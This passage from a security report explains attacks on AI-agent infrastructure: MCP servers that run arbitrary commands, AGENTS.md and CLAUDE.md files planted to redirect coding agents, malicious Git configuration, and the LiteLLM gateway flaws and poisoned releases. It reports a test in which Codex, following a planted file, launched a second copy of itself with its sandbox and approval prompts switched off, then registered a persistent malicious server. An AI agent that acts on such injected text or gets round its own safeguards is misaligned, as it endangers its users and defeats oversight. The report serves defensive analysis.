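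The documentation is now fairly explicit about the risk. Cantina quotes the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March, which describe STDIO as "arbitrary local binary execution". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the kits' STDIO transport "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers with reduced permissions has to enforce isolation themselves.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls STDIO "not inherently vulnerable" but makes an exception for a proxy, a separate service that starts servers on a client's behalf. An attacker who steals the proxy's access token can make the proxy start any program. The web applications in OX Security's research were similarly exposed, and in some of them the attacker didn't need to steal anything. The guidance recommends that proxies isolate the programs they start, log every use of STDIO and require extra authorization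 for dangerous commands. Work on the protocol itself may eventually cover isolation, since Model Context Protocol lists it as a subject for the group responsible for transports.

Before the dispute, the maintainers adopted a proposal from *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) that any client with one-click installation must show the user the full, exact command and wait for approval. This protects users installing a server on their own computer if they can judge whether the command is safe, but it doesn't protect a company whose website accepts configuration entries from visitors, because the attacker would be the one who sees the dialog.

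### Allowlists, administrators and sandboxes

A command allowlist is a list of the programs an application may start. Upsonic and Flowise allowed programs such as `python`, `npm` and `npx` because many legitimate servers need them. With the right arguments, each of these can run almost any code, so the allowlists stopped only attackers who named a forbidden program directly.

Cantina recommends a catalogue instead. The user picks an approved server by its identifier, and the application looks up the command, which the user can't edit. This would have stopped the attacks through web forms and those on Upsonic and Flowise. It would also have protected DocsGPT and Letta AI, but only if the backend enforced the catalogue, since hiding an option on the page had already failed. However, users could no longer add unapproved servers, and being able to do so may be one reason people chose an agent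 builder.

Those users could still ask an administrator. With administrator-only registration, the application accepts new STDIO entries only from the people who run it, who can usually run commands on the machine anyway. That makes Anthropic's claim about permission true again. The restriction would have blocked ordinary accounts on LangBot, self-registered accounts on Bisheng, and visitors who hadn't logged in. It would not have helped against Windsurf's flaw, where the agent changed the configuration file using the developer's permissions, and it fails if an attacker steals an administrator's password.

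A sandbox lets the command run but limits the damage. In *LibreChat MCP Stdio Remote Command Execution*, aivr describes an earlier flaw in LibreChat, a chat application. Any logged-in user could run commands with full administrator rights inside the application's Docker container, a compartment that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The container separated the attacker from the host machine but did not protect whatever LibreChat kept inside it.

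It is safer to run each local server in its own sandbox, separate from the application that starts it and without the application's keys. Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports because their products already ran commands in a sandbox. The researchers agreed that this protected other users' data, but pointed out that an attacker could still use the sandbox to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic. Limits on processor time and outgoing connections would make both uses less attractive to attackers.

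The sandbox also has to give the server the access it needs, and a hostile command run in the server's place would get the same access. The command could do very little in the sandbox of a server that searches public documentation, because that server needs only a few web addresses and no local files. If the server edits a company's source code, the command could change that code too.

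## Planted files that reconfigure coding agents

The web applications in OX Security's research accepted server entries from strangers through a form. A coding agent reads much of its configuration from files in the folder where it starts, so an attacker can reconfigure it by getting the right file into that folder. Both attacks exploit the assumption that the owner wrote the configuration, but this one does so on the developer's own computer.

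### Which files can start a program

Coding agents, and the tools they work with, read at least five kinds of file when they begin work on a project:

| File | What happens to it | Can it start a program? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` | The agent adds the text to the model's context | Only if the model decides to run a command |
| Server list, such as `.mcp.json` | The agent starts the local MCP servers on the list | Yes |
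| Project settings, such as `.claude/settings.json` | The agent applies permissions, environment values and hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session | Yes, through hooks |
| Editor tasks, such as `tasks.json` | The code editor loads the project's routine jobs | Yes |
| Git's own configuration, `.git/config` | Git reads it when the agent checks which files have changed | Yes |

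Only the instruction-file attack depends on the model following the planted text. In the other four rows, ordinary software reads a command and runs it, so the model's resistance to prompt injection makes no difference. Instruction files are still a good target because they exist to direct the agent. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex load them in every session, according to Daniel Vaughan (2026), so hostile text in one is loaded again each time.

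A developer can easily lose track of which instruction files apply. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and other agents share the `AGENTS.md` format, while Claude Code has its own `CLAUDE.md`. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read `AGENTS.md` in folders that have no `CLAUDE.md`. It looks in the folder where it starts and every folder above it.

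Criminals already use some of these files. Google Cloud describes a tasks file that was set up to download and run code, placed in a folder named as a coding challenge. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, later confirmed it was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking.

### The file in the Downloads folder

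In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, describes finding a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The company says its software stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious npm package. The agent was following the planted file, an `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder that looked like routine engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

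The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, suggest that a web page could have put the `AGENTS.md` file in the customer's Downloads folder. A page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Forever Security built a page that did this, and the news site BleepingComputer tried it and received a harmless `AGENTS.md`. David (2026) adds in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file by default and only show a notification, whereas Brave asked for approval. The demonstration shows that this method works, but not that anyone used it against this customer.

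NVIDIA's security researchers showed that a malicious code library could also plant the file and redirect Codex, although an attacker whose library is already in use can run some code on the machine anyway.

The attack also requires someone to start an agent in Downloads, which people do to tidy the folder or to work on a file they have just saved. About half of Forever Security's customers run coding agents there. A customer is presumably a company, and one employee may be enough to count it, so the figure is weak evidence of how many developers do this. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in Downloads on those customers' machines.

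### Testing the file on Codex

Weizman and Samet ran the customer's file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Whatever task the researchers gave it, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package.

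This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the real package ran only once. All the attempts tested essentially one attack, so the rate doesn't apply to planted instructions in general. The file was 13 KB long, with the install step near the end, and Markovic reports that a short request to install a package gets refused.

Codex's sandbox blocked the network access that the installation needed. Codex got around this by starting a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. A sandbox does little good if the agent inside can start another agent outside it. David says that the planted file contained instructions to switch off these protections, while KIberblick quotes Forever Security's description of the option that did so as "a flag the model wrote itself". Both may be true, if the model wrote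 the flag because it was following those instructions.

The settings change made the attack persistent. Codex added an MCP server called "project tools" to the settings file for the whole computer, with a start command that installed the malicious package. Every later Codex session would run that command, even in a project unrelated to Downloads. Deleting the `AGENTS.md` would not have stopped this, because the server entry would still be there.

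The effect the package would have had is less clear. David notes that it belongs to a campaign that delivers Windows malware, but the planted file used a macOS utility to install it. The malware might have done little harm on a Mac, though an attacker could put a different package in the same file.

### The Claude Code variant and the vendors' replies

To see whether other agents had the same weakness, the researchers wrote a `CLAUDE.md` with instructions for Claude Code to change the project setting that holds the web address for its model requests. They described the new address as a company's internal gateway, but it was their own server. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code made the change and then sent the user's login token to that server with its requests.

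KIberblick reports that the researchers tried a captured token on Anthropic's real service, which accepted them as the user. Their server could also answer in place of the model, so it could send commands for Claude Code to run in the next session. They ran code within the original session about a fifth of the time. VPNLab.io reports that they ran code half the time, but the other three accounts apply that figure to the settings change or the leaked token.

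Forever Security found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex. That is probably right, but the two tests used different files with different aims, so the 90% and 50% figures aren't directly comparable. It is also unclear what stopped the other half of the attempts on Claude Code. KIberblick credits the approval prompt. Markovic says that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and also often refuses changes that look wrong, so some attempts may have failed because the model refused.

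According to VPNLab.io, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own directory. Forever Security said there was nothing for either company to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

This places too little responsibility on the vendors. An agent has to read `AGENTS.md` to learn how to run a project's tests, but text in that file shouldn't be enough to register a server for the whole computer. The vendors could also make agents check where an instruction file came from. Windows and macOS usually mark files downloaded by a browser and use the mark to warn people before a downloaded program runs. An agent could look for the same mark and ask before following the file. The mark can disappear when someone copies a file or unpacks an archive, but the check would cover the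 route that Forever Security demonstrated.

### Commands in Git's configuration

On 1 September 2026 Manifold Security, another company that studies AI agents, published eight flaws in seven coding agents. The attacks work without tricking the model. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, keeps each project's configuration in a hidden folder called `.git`. One performance setting, `core.fsmonitor`, contains a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Agents have Git check for changes in the background, so if an attacker has written the setting, that check starts the attacker's program.

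The program runs with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). In the open-source agent goose, it ran before the agent had contacted a model. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the folder.

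When a developer uses Git to clone a project (download a copy of it), the copy gets a fresh configuration without the hostile setting. The setting survives only if the whole folder arrives as files, for example in an archive, on a USB stick or through a shared drive. The attack therefore doesn't work through most of the code developers fetch from the internet. But Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* points out that colleagues often share files this way, as do consultants and their clients.

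Four of the eight flaws were still open when Manifold retested them on the day of publication. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, from a company that sells a competing kind of protection, lists most of the vendors' replies:

| Agent | State on 1 September 2026 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 | Acknowledged the report |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line agent, and in the desktop versions | Published three CVEs |
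| Cursor | Fixed | Not listed by grith |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed by version 2.1.196 | Closed as a duplicate of a report from the same day |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | Open in version 2.1.252 | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
| Qwen Code | Open in version 0.22.3 | Accepted the report |
| Grok Build | Open in version 1.0.13 | Closed as a duplicate of an earlier report |
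| Hermes Agent | Open in version 0.21.0 | Did not assess the report |

Anthropic seems to have made a broader fix soon afterwards. grith inferred from text inside Claude Code 2.1.263 and two later versions that they blank the dangerous setting when they call Git. In grith's test, blanking the setting stopped the attack. An optional protection that Git's developers added in 2022 did not stop it, because that protection covers only repositories inside another project. The broader fix probably closes the `ultrareview` flaw too, though grith did not retry that attack.

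The security researcher Justin Steven had already described the trick in 2022, and Git's developers said they had no plans to change how such settings behave. The Hacker News traces similar flaws in two families of code editors to 2021 and 2022. Anthropic fixed the problem once, in November 2025, by waiting until the user had trusted the folder before checking its Git status, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026. A regular test that opens a malicious folder and checks that nothing runs would have a good chance of catching this kind of regression.

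Users can also miss a fix because nobody tells them about it. In July, Manifold reported that a project could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the user had trusted it, even with the sandbox on. Cursor shipped a fix within three days but closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. A company that relies on advisories to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to prioritize this one.

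### Earlier flaws in Claude Code's project settings

A flaw that works through an ordinary clone is more useful to most attackers. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, describes several such flaws in Claude Code. A malicious project could use hooks, MCP server entries and environment values to run commands or steal a user's Anthropic API key, and the victim only had to clone the project and open it.

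Check Point found three flaws, two of which have CVE numbers. TechRadar reports severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for CVE-2025-59536, which let a project run commands, and 5.3 for CVE-2026-21852, which exposed the key. According to HackerNoon (2026), the key could leak before the user confirmed that they trusted the project.

Anthropic patched all three before Check Point published its account in February 2026, but it took several attempts. According to Machine Herald (2026), Check Point reported the hooks problem on 21 July 2025 and Anthropic released a fix on 26 August. A week later, Check Point reported a way around the consent step, which Anthropic patched on 22 September. Check Point reported the key leak on 28 October, and Anthropic patched it on 28 December. Anthropic's fixes made the warning about a project's configuration clearer and blocked the project's servers and network requests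 until the user accepted it.

The key leak and Forever Security's later attack both used the setting for the address where Claude Code sends its requests. The patch prevents a newly opened project from redirecting those requests before the user trusts the folder, but it can't prevent the agent from making the same change itself in a folder the user already trusts.

The *Cuckoo Attack* paper of September 2025 described this kind of attack in general terms. An attacker gets an agent to write a command into a configuration file, and the command then runs during routine work without the user seeing it. Developers seldom reopen these files while everything works, so the command can stay there for a long time. It can also reach colleagues through a shared project. The researchers demonstrated the attack on nine pairings of an agent and a code editor. No single patch could fix all nine, so the paper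 gives vendors seven checks to apply to their products.

### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Most of the fixes so far depend on asking users whether they trust the folder. This gives a developer who has opened a stranger's project a chance to stop before any of its settings take effect, but the developer may not know what answering "yes" allows.

In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, which describes how a cloned project could run code outside the sandbox after a user answered one prompt with a single keypress in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI or GitHub Copilot. On the automated machines that build and test software, the attack needed no keypress because no user is there to ask. Anthropic rejected the report. According to FixVibeCode's summary, Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration.

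This position has some merit. A developer who is about to build and test a project will run its code anyway, and no dialog could list everything that code might do. But many people open an unfamiliar project only to have an agent explain it, with no reason to expect a server to start. FixVibeCode adds that, of the agents tested, Claude Code gave the least information in its dialog. Gemini CLI told users what was about to run and let them decide on each MCP server separately. Anthropic could do the same without giving up its view of consent.

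Trust in a folder also persists when the folder's contents change. A user who let Codex work in Downloads in June has in effect approved whatever a website saves there in October. This resembles a rug pull, except that the attacker doesn't need to control anything the user approved. Agents could reduce the problem by never remembering trust for Downloads or the home directory, and by asking again when an instruction or settings file appears or changes in a trusted folder.

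Even a perfect trust dialog wouldn't cover ordinary text files. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which a project's README, the introductory file found in nearly every repository, recommended running a security-checking script. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, it read the README and ran the script, which started the attacker's program. Claude Code shows its trust warning for files such as `.mcp.json`, but not for a README. The attack is a prompt injection through data, which a list of dangerous file names can't prevent.

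### Why approval prompts wear out

Approving each new server separately is a better defence than trusting a whole folder, because the user can judge one command more easily than a whole project. Separate approval would have interrupted the Codex attack if Codex had shown the user the new "project tools" entry and its command before first starting the server. The agent must not be able to answer the prompt or edit the record of approvals, because a planted file could include instructions to do either.

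But an approval prompt works only if the developer reads it. Nearly every request from a coding agent is harmless, so a developer who has approved a hundred test runs has learned that reading the details makes no difference. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports a similar effect for other computer security warnings. Brain scans showed that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. The scans measured attention, not decisions about real work, so they support this explanation but don't show how many bad requests a tired developer would approve.

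Codex users can avoid both constant prompts and letting the agent run unchecked, although Backslash Security, which sells tools for securing AI coding, argues that they have to choose between the two. The agent can run routine commands in a sandbox without asking, and prompt the developer only for rare events, such as a new server, a new address for model requests or an attempt to leave the sandbox. These prompts might appear once a week, rarely enough to be worth reading.

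The approval prompt also has to describe what will really happen. Hyrax (2026) describes an attack called SymJack, in which a user approved what looked like a harmless file copy. The project contained a disguised link to another location, so the copy wrote an MCP configuration chosen by the attacker.

### Protecting and reviewing the settings

A more dependable defence is to stop the agent from editing its own settings. If Codex could not have written to its machine-wide settings file, the planted instructions could not have registered a server there, however persuasive they were. The operating system should enforce this for the agent and every program it starts, since Codex escaped its sandbox by starting another copy of itself. Operating-system enforcement would also stop SymJack, because it checks where a file actually ends up.

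With this restriction, users would have to set up new servers themselves or approve the change in a window that the agent can't control. Most people add servers rarely enough to put up with this. A planted file could still get the agent to install a package directly, so the sandbox would still have to block that.

A company can have developers review instruction and settings files as they review code, and require a second person to approve any change to `AGENTS.md`, `.mcp.json` or the hooks in a project's settings. The reviewer has to read the whole file, because the one in Forever Security's case was mostly dull, reasonable advice. Review also helps when the attacker works through the agent. The IssueTrojanBench study, summarised in Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), included attacks in which bug reports contained instructions for the agent to weaken the rules in its own instruction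 file. If the agent has to submit that edit for review, a person can reject it before it affects anyone else.

Code review doesn't cover files in Downloads or settings in the home directory, because they aren't part of a project. It doesn't cover `.git/config` either, because Git leaves its own configuration out of the changes that developers share. Manifold therefore recommends inspecting that file before starting an agent in any project received as a folder, and assuming that any program named in its settings could run. Few people will remember to do this every time. Asking the sender for an address to clone from is easier, because cloning doesn't copy the sender's Git settings.

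## The attacks on the LiteLLM gateway

A break-in at a gateway can expose every key that a company's agents use, whereas a planted settings file compromises one developer's agent. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI that lets programs call models from many providers in a single format. Companies use it to avoid depending on one provider and to manage their keys and costs centrally, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. In 2026 attackers exploited several flaws in LiteLLM's access controls. These flaws involve the assumption that anyone who can reach a gateway may use it. Attackers also twice published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

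### The keys inside a gateway

When a company's support chatbot needs a language model, for example, it sends its request to the gateway with a virtual key, which the gateway issued and which works only there. The gateway looks up the key in its database, checks that the chatbot still has money in its budget, and forwards the request to a provider such as OpenAI with the company's real key, which the chatbot's developers never see. LiteLLM can similarly pass an agent's tool calls to the MCP servers that an administrator has connected.

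Microsoft lists four main kinds of secret that such a gateway may hold:

| Secret | Purpose | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | Authorise requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers | Use the models at the company's expense, without going through the gateway |
| Master key | Gives an administrator control of the gateway | Issue new virtual keys and change settings |
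| Virtual keys | Identify each team or application to the gateway | Use the gateway within that key's limits |
| Database connection string | Contains the address and password of the gateway's database | Read the keys and settings stored there |

### How the access checks failed

An administrator who adds an MCP server to LiteLLM can test the connection before saving the entry. The test page sends the full server entry to the gateway, which tries to connect. For a local STDIO server, the gateway starts the program named in the entry, and the program runs with the gateway's permissions. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42271, the test required a valid key but did not check the user's role. Anyone with an ordinary virtual key could therefore run commands on the gateway.

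OX Security found this mistake in a dozen products, including LiteLLM itself under another CVE number. LiteLLM already required the administrator role to save a server entry, according to the advisory in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. The developers seem to have overlooked that testing an entry also runs it. Version 1.83.7 requires the administrator role to save or test an entry.

On its own, CVE-2026-42271 is mainly useful to insiders and people with stolen keys. CVE-2026-48710 could remove the need for a key. It is a flaw in Starlette, a Python framework that handles web requests for LiteLLM and many other applications. Every web request contains a path, which names the page the caller wants, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette used the path to decide which code to run, but it also used the Host header, without validating it, to rebuild the full web address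 for applications to read. A malformed header could make the path in the rebuilt address differ from the real one. A login check that used the rebuilt address might then treat the request as one for a page that needs no login, while Starlette ran the code for a page that does.

With both flaws present, an attacker on the internet could run commands on some gateways without a key. Microsoft limits this to "affected configurations", because an application is exposed only if its login check relies on the rebuilt address.

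Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-59822 without either of the other two flaws. It affected the address where agents reach MCP tools through the gateway. Callers send a credential in a header, and Corgea explains that LiteLLM accepted either an ordinary LiteLLM key or an OAuth token, which it was supposed to pass along to an MCP server behind the gateway. NVD's *CVE-2026-59822 Detail* (2026) describes how, when a credential failed the key check, LiteLLM treated it as an OAuth token and replaced the failed result with an empty authorization record. Later code accepted the empty record, so any invented token worked.

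A stranger could then list and call the company's MCP tools, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). This makes the gateway a confused deputy but does not by itself let the stranger run commands on the gateway's machine. According to CyberExperts, LiteLLM 1.84.0 passes a token along only if the target server uses OAuth, and refuses the request if it can't determine whether the server does.

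The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used in practice. All three are in it:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271, commands run by the MCP server test | LiteLLM 1.74.2 to before 1.83.7 | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | 8 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-48710, login checks that read the wrong path | Starlette before 1.0.1 | Starlette 1.0.1 | 2 September 2026 |
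| CVE-2026-59822, failed key check that granted access | LiteLLM before 1.84.0 | LiteLLM 1.84.0 | 2 September 2026 |

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reports the September additions, and US federal agencies had until 16 September to deal with both. Wiz, a cloud security company, also saw attackers use CVE-2026-59822 against decoy servers.

Administrators could easily have underestimated each of the first two flaws on its own. According to the record for CVE-2026-42271, an attacker needs a valid key, and one rating in GCVE gives the Starlette flaw a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10. Fixes for both were available by late May, but CISA did not note that attackers could chain them until the September listing. Starlette is also easy to miss because it is installed as part of other software. GCVE's record links to sixteen Red Hat security updates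 for the flaw. An administrator who had updated LiteLLM to exactly 1.83.7 after the June warning was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-59822.

Attackers had already exploited a fourth flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the spring. LiteLLM's key check put the caller's key directly into a database query instead of passing it as a parameter, which let attackers read the gateway's database. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reports that attacks began days after the flaw became public. According to NVD, CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 8 May and gave agencies three days to act.

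### The intrusion Microsoft recorded

In August 2026, Microsoft described an attack on a company's LiteLLM gateway, along with intrusions into two other AI platforms. It divided the LiteLLM attack into six stages.

The attacker's code first read the gateway process's environment variables and picked out anything that looked like a provider key, the master key, a password or the database connection string. It then sent these to the attacker's server, trying three methods in case the machine lacked one or a firewall blocked it.

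In the second stage, the attacker used the gateway to download a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service. In the third, that program checked what permissions it had, which network ports were open and whether other people's mining software was running. In the fourth, the attacker prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency by tuning the processor and removing scheduled jobs that belonged to rival miners. The attacker evidently expected competition for a machine like this one, but the removal command would have run whether or not there were any such jobs, so it doesn't prove that somebody else had already broken in.

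The fifth stage was probably worse for the company than the mining. The attacker took the database connection string from the gateway's environment, connected to the database on Microsoft's Azure cloud and copied the tables of models and virtual keys. According to Microsoft, these tables could also contain provider keys, so keeping those keys out of the environment might not have protected them.

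Finally, the attacker took steps to keep access, including adding a login key to a service account, leaving hidden programs that restarted themselves, and marking files so that ordinary attempts to delete them would fail. Updating LiteLLM at this point would have fixed the flaw but left the login key in place. The stolen provider keys would also have kept working until someone replaced them.

Microsoft's monitoring recorded these actions, but Microsoft inferred how the attacker got in. It "assesses with high confidence" that entry "likely occurred" through the exposed gateway, and calls this consistent with CVE-2026-42271 and the Starlette flaw. The inference about the gateway is well supported because the malicious commands came from the gateway's own process.

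The evidence for those two flaws is weaker. Microsoft reports no record of the web request that began the attack, and someone with a stolen virtual key could have used CVE-2026-42271 without the Starlette flaw. Updating Starlette would have stopped an attacker without a key, but not one with a stolen key. Updating LiteLLM should have stopped both, because an ordinary virtual key no longer gives access to the test.

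### The tampered packages of March and October

An attacker who can't break into a gateway may be able to tamper with its software before the owner installs it. On 24 March 2026, malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the project's release process and uploaded them directly.

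LiteLLM's developers believe the attack started with Trivy, a security scanner they ran whenever they built a new version. According to Integrity360, attackers had earlier broken into Trivy's own project, and on 19 March they distributed a copy of the scanner that stole credentials. LiteLLM's build process did not pin the scanner's version, so it picked up the malicious copy, which stole the token for publishing on PyPI. Pinning the version would probably have prevented this.

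The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the package. Version 1.82.8 included a startup file that Python reads every time it starts, so installing the package was enough for the code to run.

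Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, although in the same notice it warns anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which reposts Snyk's account, gives about three hours. A company checking its records should use the longest window, because replacing a few keys needlessly does far less harm than missing a theft. The damage is also uncertain. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the packages *may* have exposed credentials from 2,500 organisations.

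The official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, was safe in March because its developers had pinned the libraries inside it. Afterwards they built a new release process with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing their Docker images.

On 21 October this new process published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an account from LiteLLM's staff, traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally put in a public repository in May. The key belonged to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key. Copies that strangers had already made therefore still worked.

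In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and stole three tokens in all, including a GitHub token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. According to LiteLLM's early findings, summarised in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), developers' tokens came from the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway that the company had left open to the internet. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. Requiring a second person to approve each release gives no protection when one attacker can act as both people.

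The October package was harder to detect than the March ones. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that in March the security company Endor Labs found malicious code on PyPI that was missing from the public source on GitHub, so comparing the two would have exposed it. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the official process built and signed the October package, so a signature check would have passed. The official Docker images were also malicious this time.

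The October code stole much the same credentials as the March code, along with passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that it also left a backdoor, and that the credential stealer and the backdoor both ran whenever Python started. The tool that installs Python packages is itself a Python program, so users have to delete the malicious files before they use it to install a clean version.

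The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker images were available for about two and a half hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, including automated ones. In March, Snyk gave a rate of 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day, which is about 245,000 in 104 minutes. If the rate was similar in October, four out of five downloads in that time were of other versions, presumably because many users had pinned one.

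Those who did get it had little time to react. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could use, so a company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late.

### What treating a gateway as Tier 0 would change

Microsoft advises companies to treat AI gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Tier 0 means the systems that control access to everything else. Brandefense, a security company, compares gateways to the service that checks every employee's login, which seems right for a gateway that holds a whole company's keys. But it says companies typically run them as development tools, with default settings and open to the internet. How much each part of the advice helps depends on what the attacker has obtained.

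Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, instead of sharing the master key. Suppose twenty teams each have a limit of $500 a month. Someone who steals one team's key can spend at most that much in a month, and the administrator can cancel the key without disturbing the other teams. These limits don't apply if someone steals the provider key and uses it directly with the provider, so the company also needs a limit on its provider account, perhaps $10,000 in this case. Spending limits also don't restrict permissions, so an attacker with a key limited to one dollar could still exploit CVE-2026-42271 to run commands on the gateway.

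Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them only to approved programs, instead of in the gateway's environment. In the attack Microsoft recorded, this would have kept the provider keys out of the first data the attacker stole. It would also have kept them out of the database if the gateway had stored only references to the vault there. However, the gateway has to fetch the keys to use them, so an attacker who can run commands as the gateway can probably fetch them too. The vault still makes the theft slower and, because it can log every request, easier to notice. It also makes replacing the keys afterwards much quicker.

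Keeping the administration page off the public internet would have helped more, because it should have stopped the entry route that Microsoft considers likely, at least for an attacker outside the company's network. LiteLLM's own October incident is even better evidence, because a stranger could use the leaked master key only by reaching the system it opened. The company could have prevented the attack by either revoking the key in May or putting the system behind a private network, but it did neither.

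If a gateway has to accept requests from outside, for example from a mobile app, the company can expose only the addresses that the app needs. For gateways that couldn't be updated immediately, LiteLLM's advisory suggested blocking the two test addresses at a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests before the gateway does. This should have worked even against the Starlette flaw, because a proxy normally checks the real path of a request, which a malformed Host header doesn't change.

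Microsoft also recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those the gateway needs. This probably gives most companies the most protection for the effort, because a gateway contacts only a short, predictable list of model providers and tools. A strict list would have blocked connections to the unfamiliar addresses in Microsoft's case and to the lookalike LiteLLM domains that received the stolen data in March and October. It works whether the attacker got in through a software flaw or a malicious package. The list also needs to cover domain name lookups, because the intruder in Microsoft's case hid data in them.

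Microsoft recommends restricting the database with a private connection and an account with few permissions. The private connection would stop someone from using a stolen connection string elsewhere. Both measures help less against an attacker who is already on the gateway, as in this case, because the gateway has to be able to read the database tables.

A waiting period for updates would have worked better here than against `postmark-mcp`. Both sets of malicious packages were gone within a day, so even a two-day wait would have kept them out. But the same wait would have used up most of the three days that CISA allowed for fixing CVE-2026-42208, which attackers were already exploiting. Urgent fixes therefore again need an exception, though a company that already keeps its gateway off the internet can take longer to check them.

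### One place to enforce rules and one place to lose

If the company gave up the gateway, its keys would go back to laptops and individual applications, where the October malware would have collected them just as easily from anyone who installed it. The company would also lose its central budgets, its logs and the ability to cut off a team's access in one step.

Suppose fifty developers each keep one provider key on a laptop, and each laptop has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. The company loses one key a year on average. If it moves all fifty keys to a gateway with the same 2% chance, the average is still one key a year, but the company now loses all fifty at once or none. Most companies would prefer the steady small loss, because they can replace one key in an afternoon, while losing fifty may stop every AI product they run. So a gateway has to be clearly harder to break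 into than a laptop, or its other benefits have to make up for the risk of losing every key at once.

In 2026, CISA listed three flaws in LiteLLM and one in Starlette as exploited between May and September, and attackers tampered with LiteLLM's releases twice. An internet-facing gateway that its owner updated every few months was probably a worse place to keep keys than the laptops. A gateway on a private network, updated promptly and allowed to make only a short list of outgoing connections, would have avoided most of the attacks described here.

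A large company can also limit the loss by running several gateways. If customer-facing products and internal experiments use separate gateways with different provider keys, a careless experiment can't expose the products' keys. It may also help to separate the gateway for models from the one for MCP tools, since three of the four listed flaws are worse on one than on the other. For example, CVE-2026-59822 gives a stranger nothing on a gateway with no tools connected. Each extra gateway needs its own updates and monitoring, so this suits companies with the staff to do that. A team of five with two provider keys would probably do better to skip the gateway and set spending limits in its provider accounts.

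## Platforms that configure and run many agents

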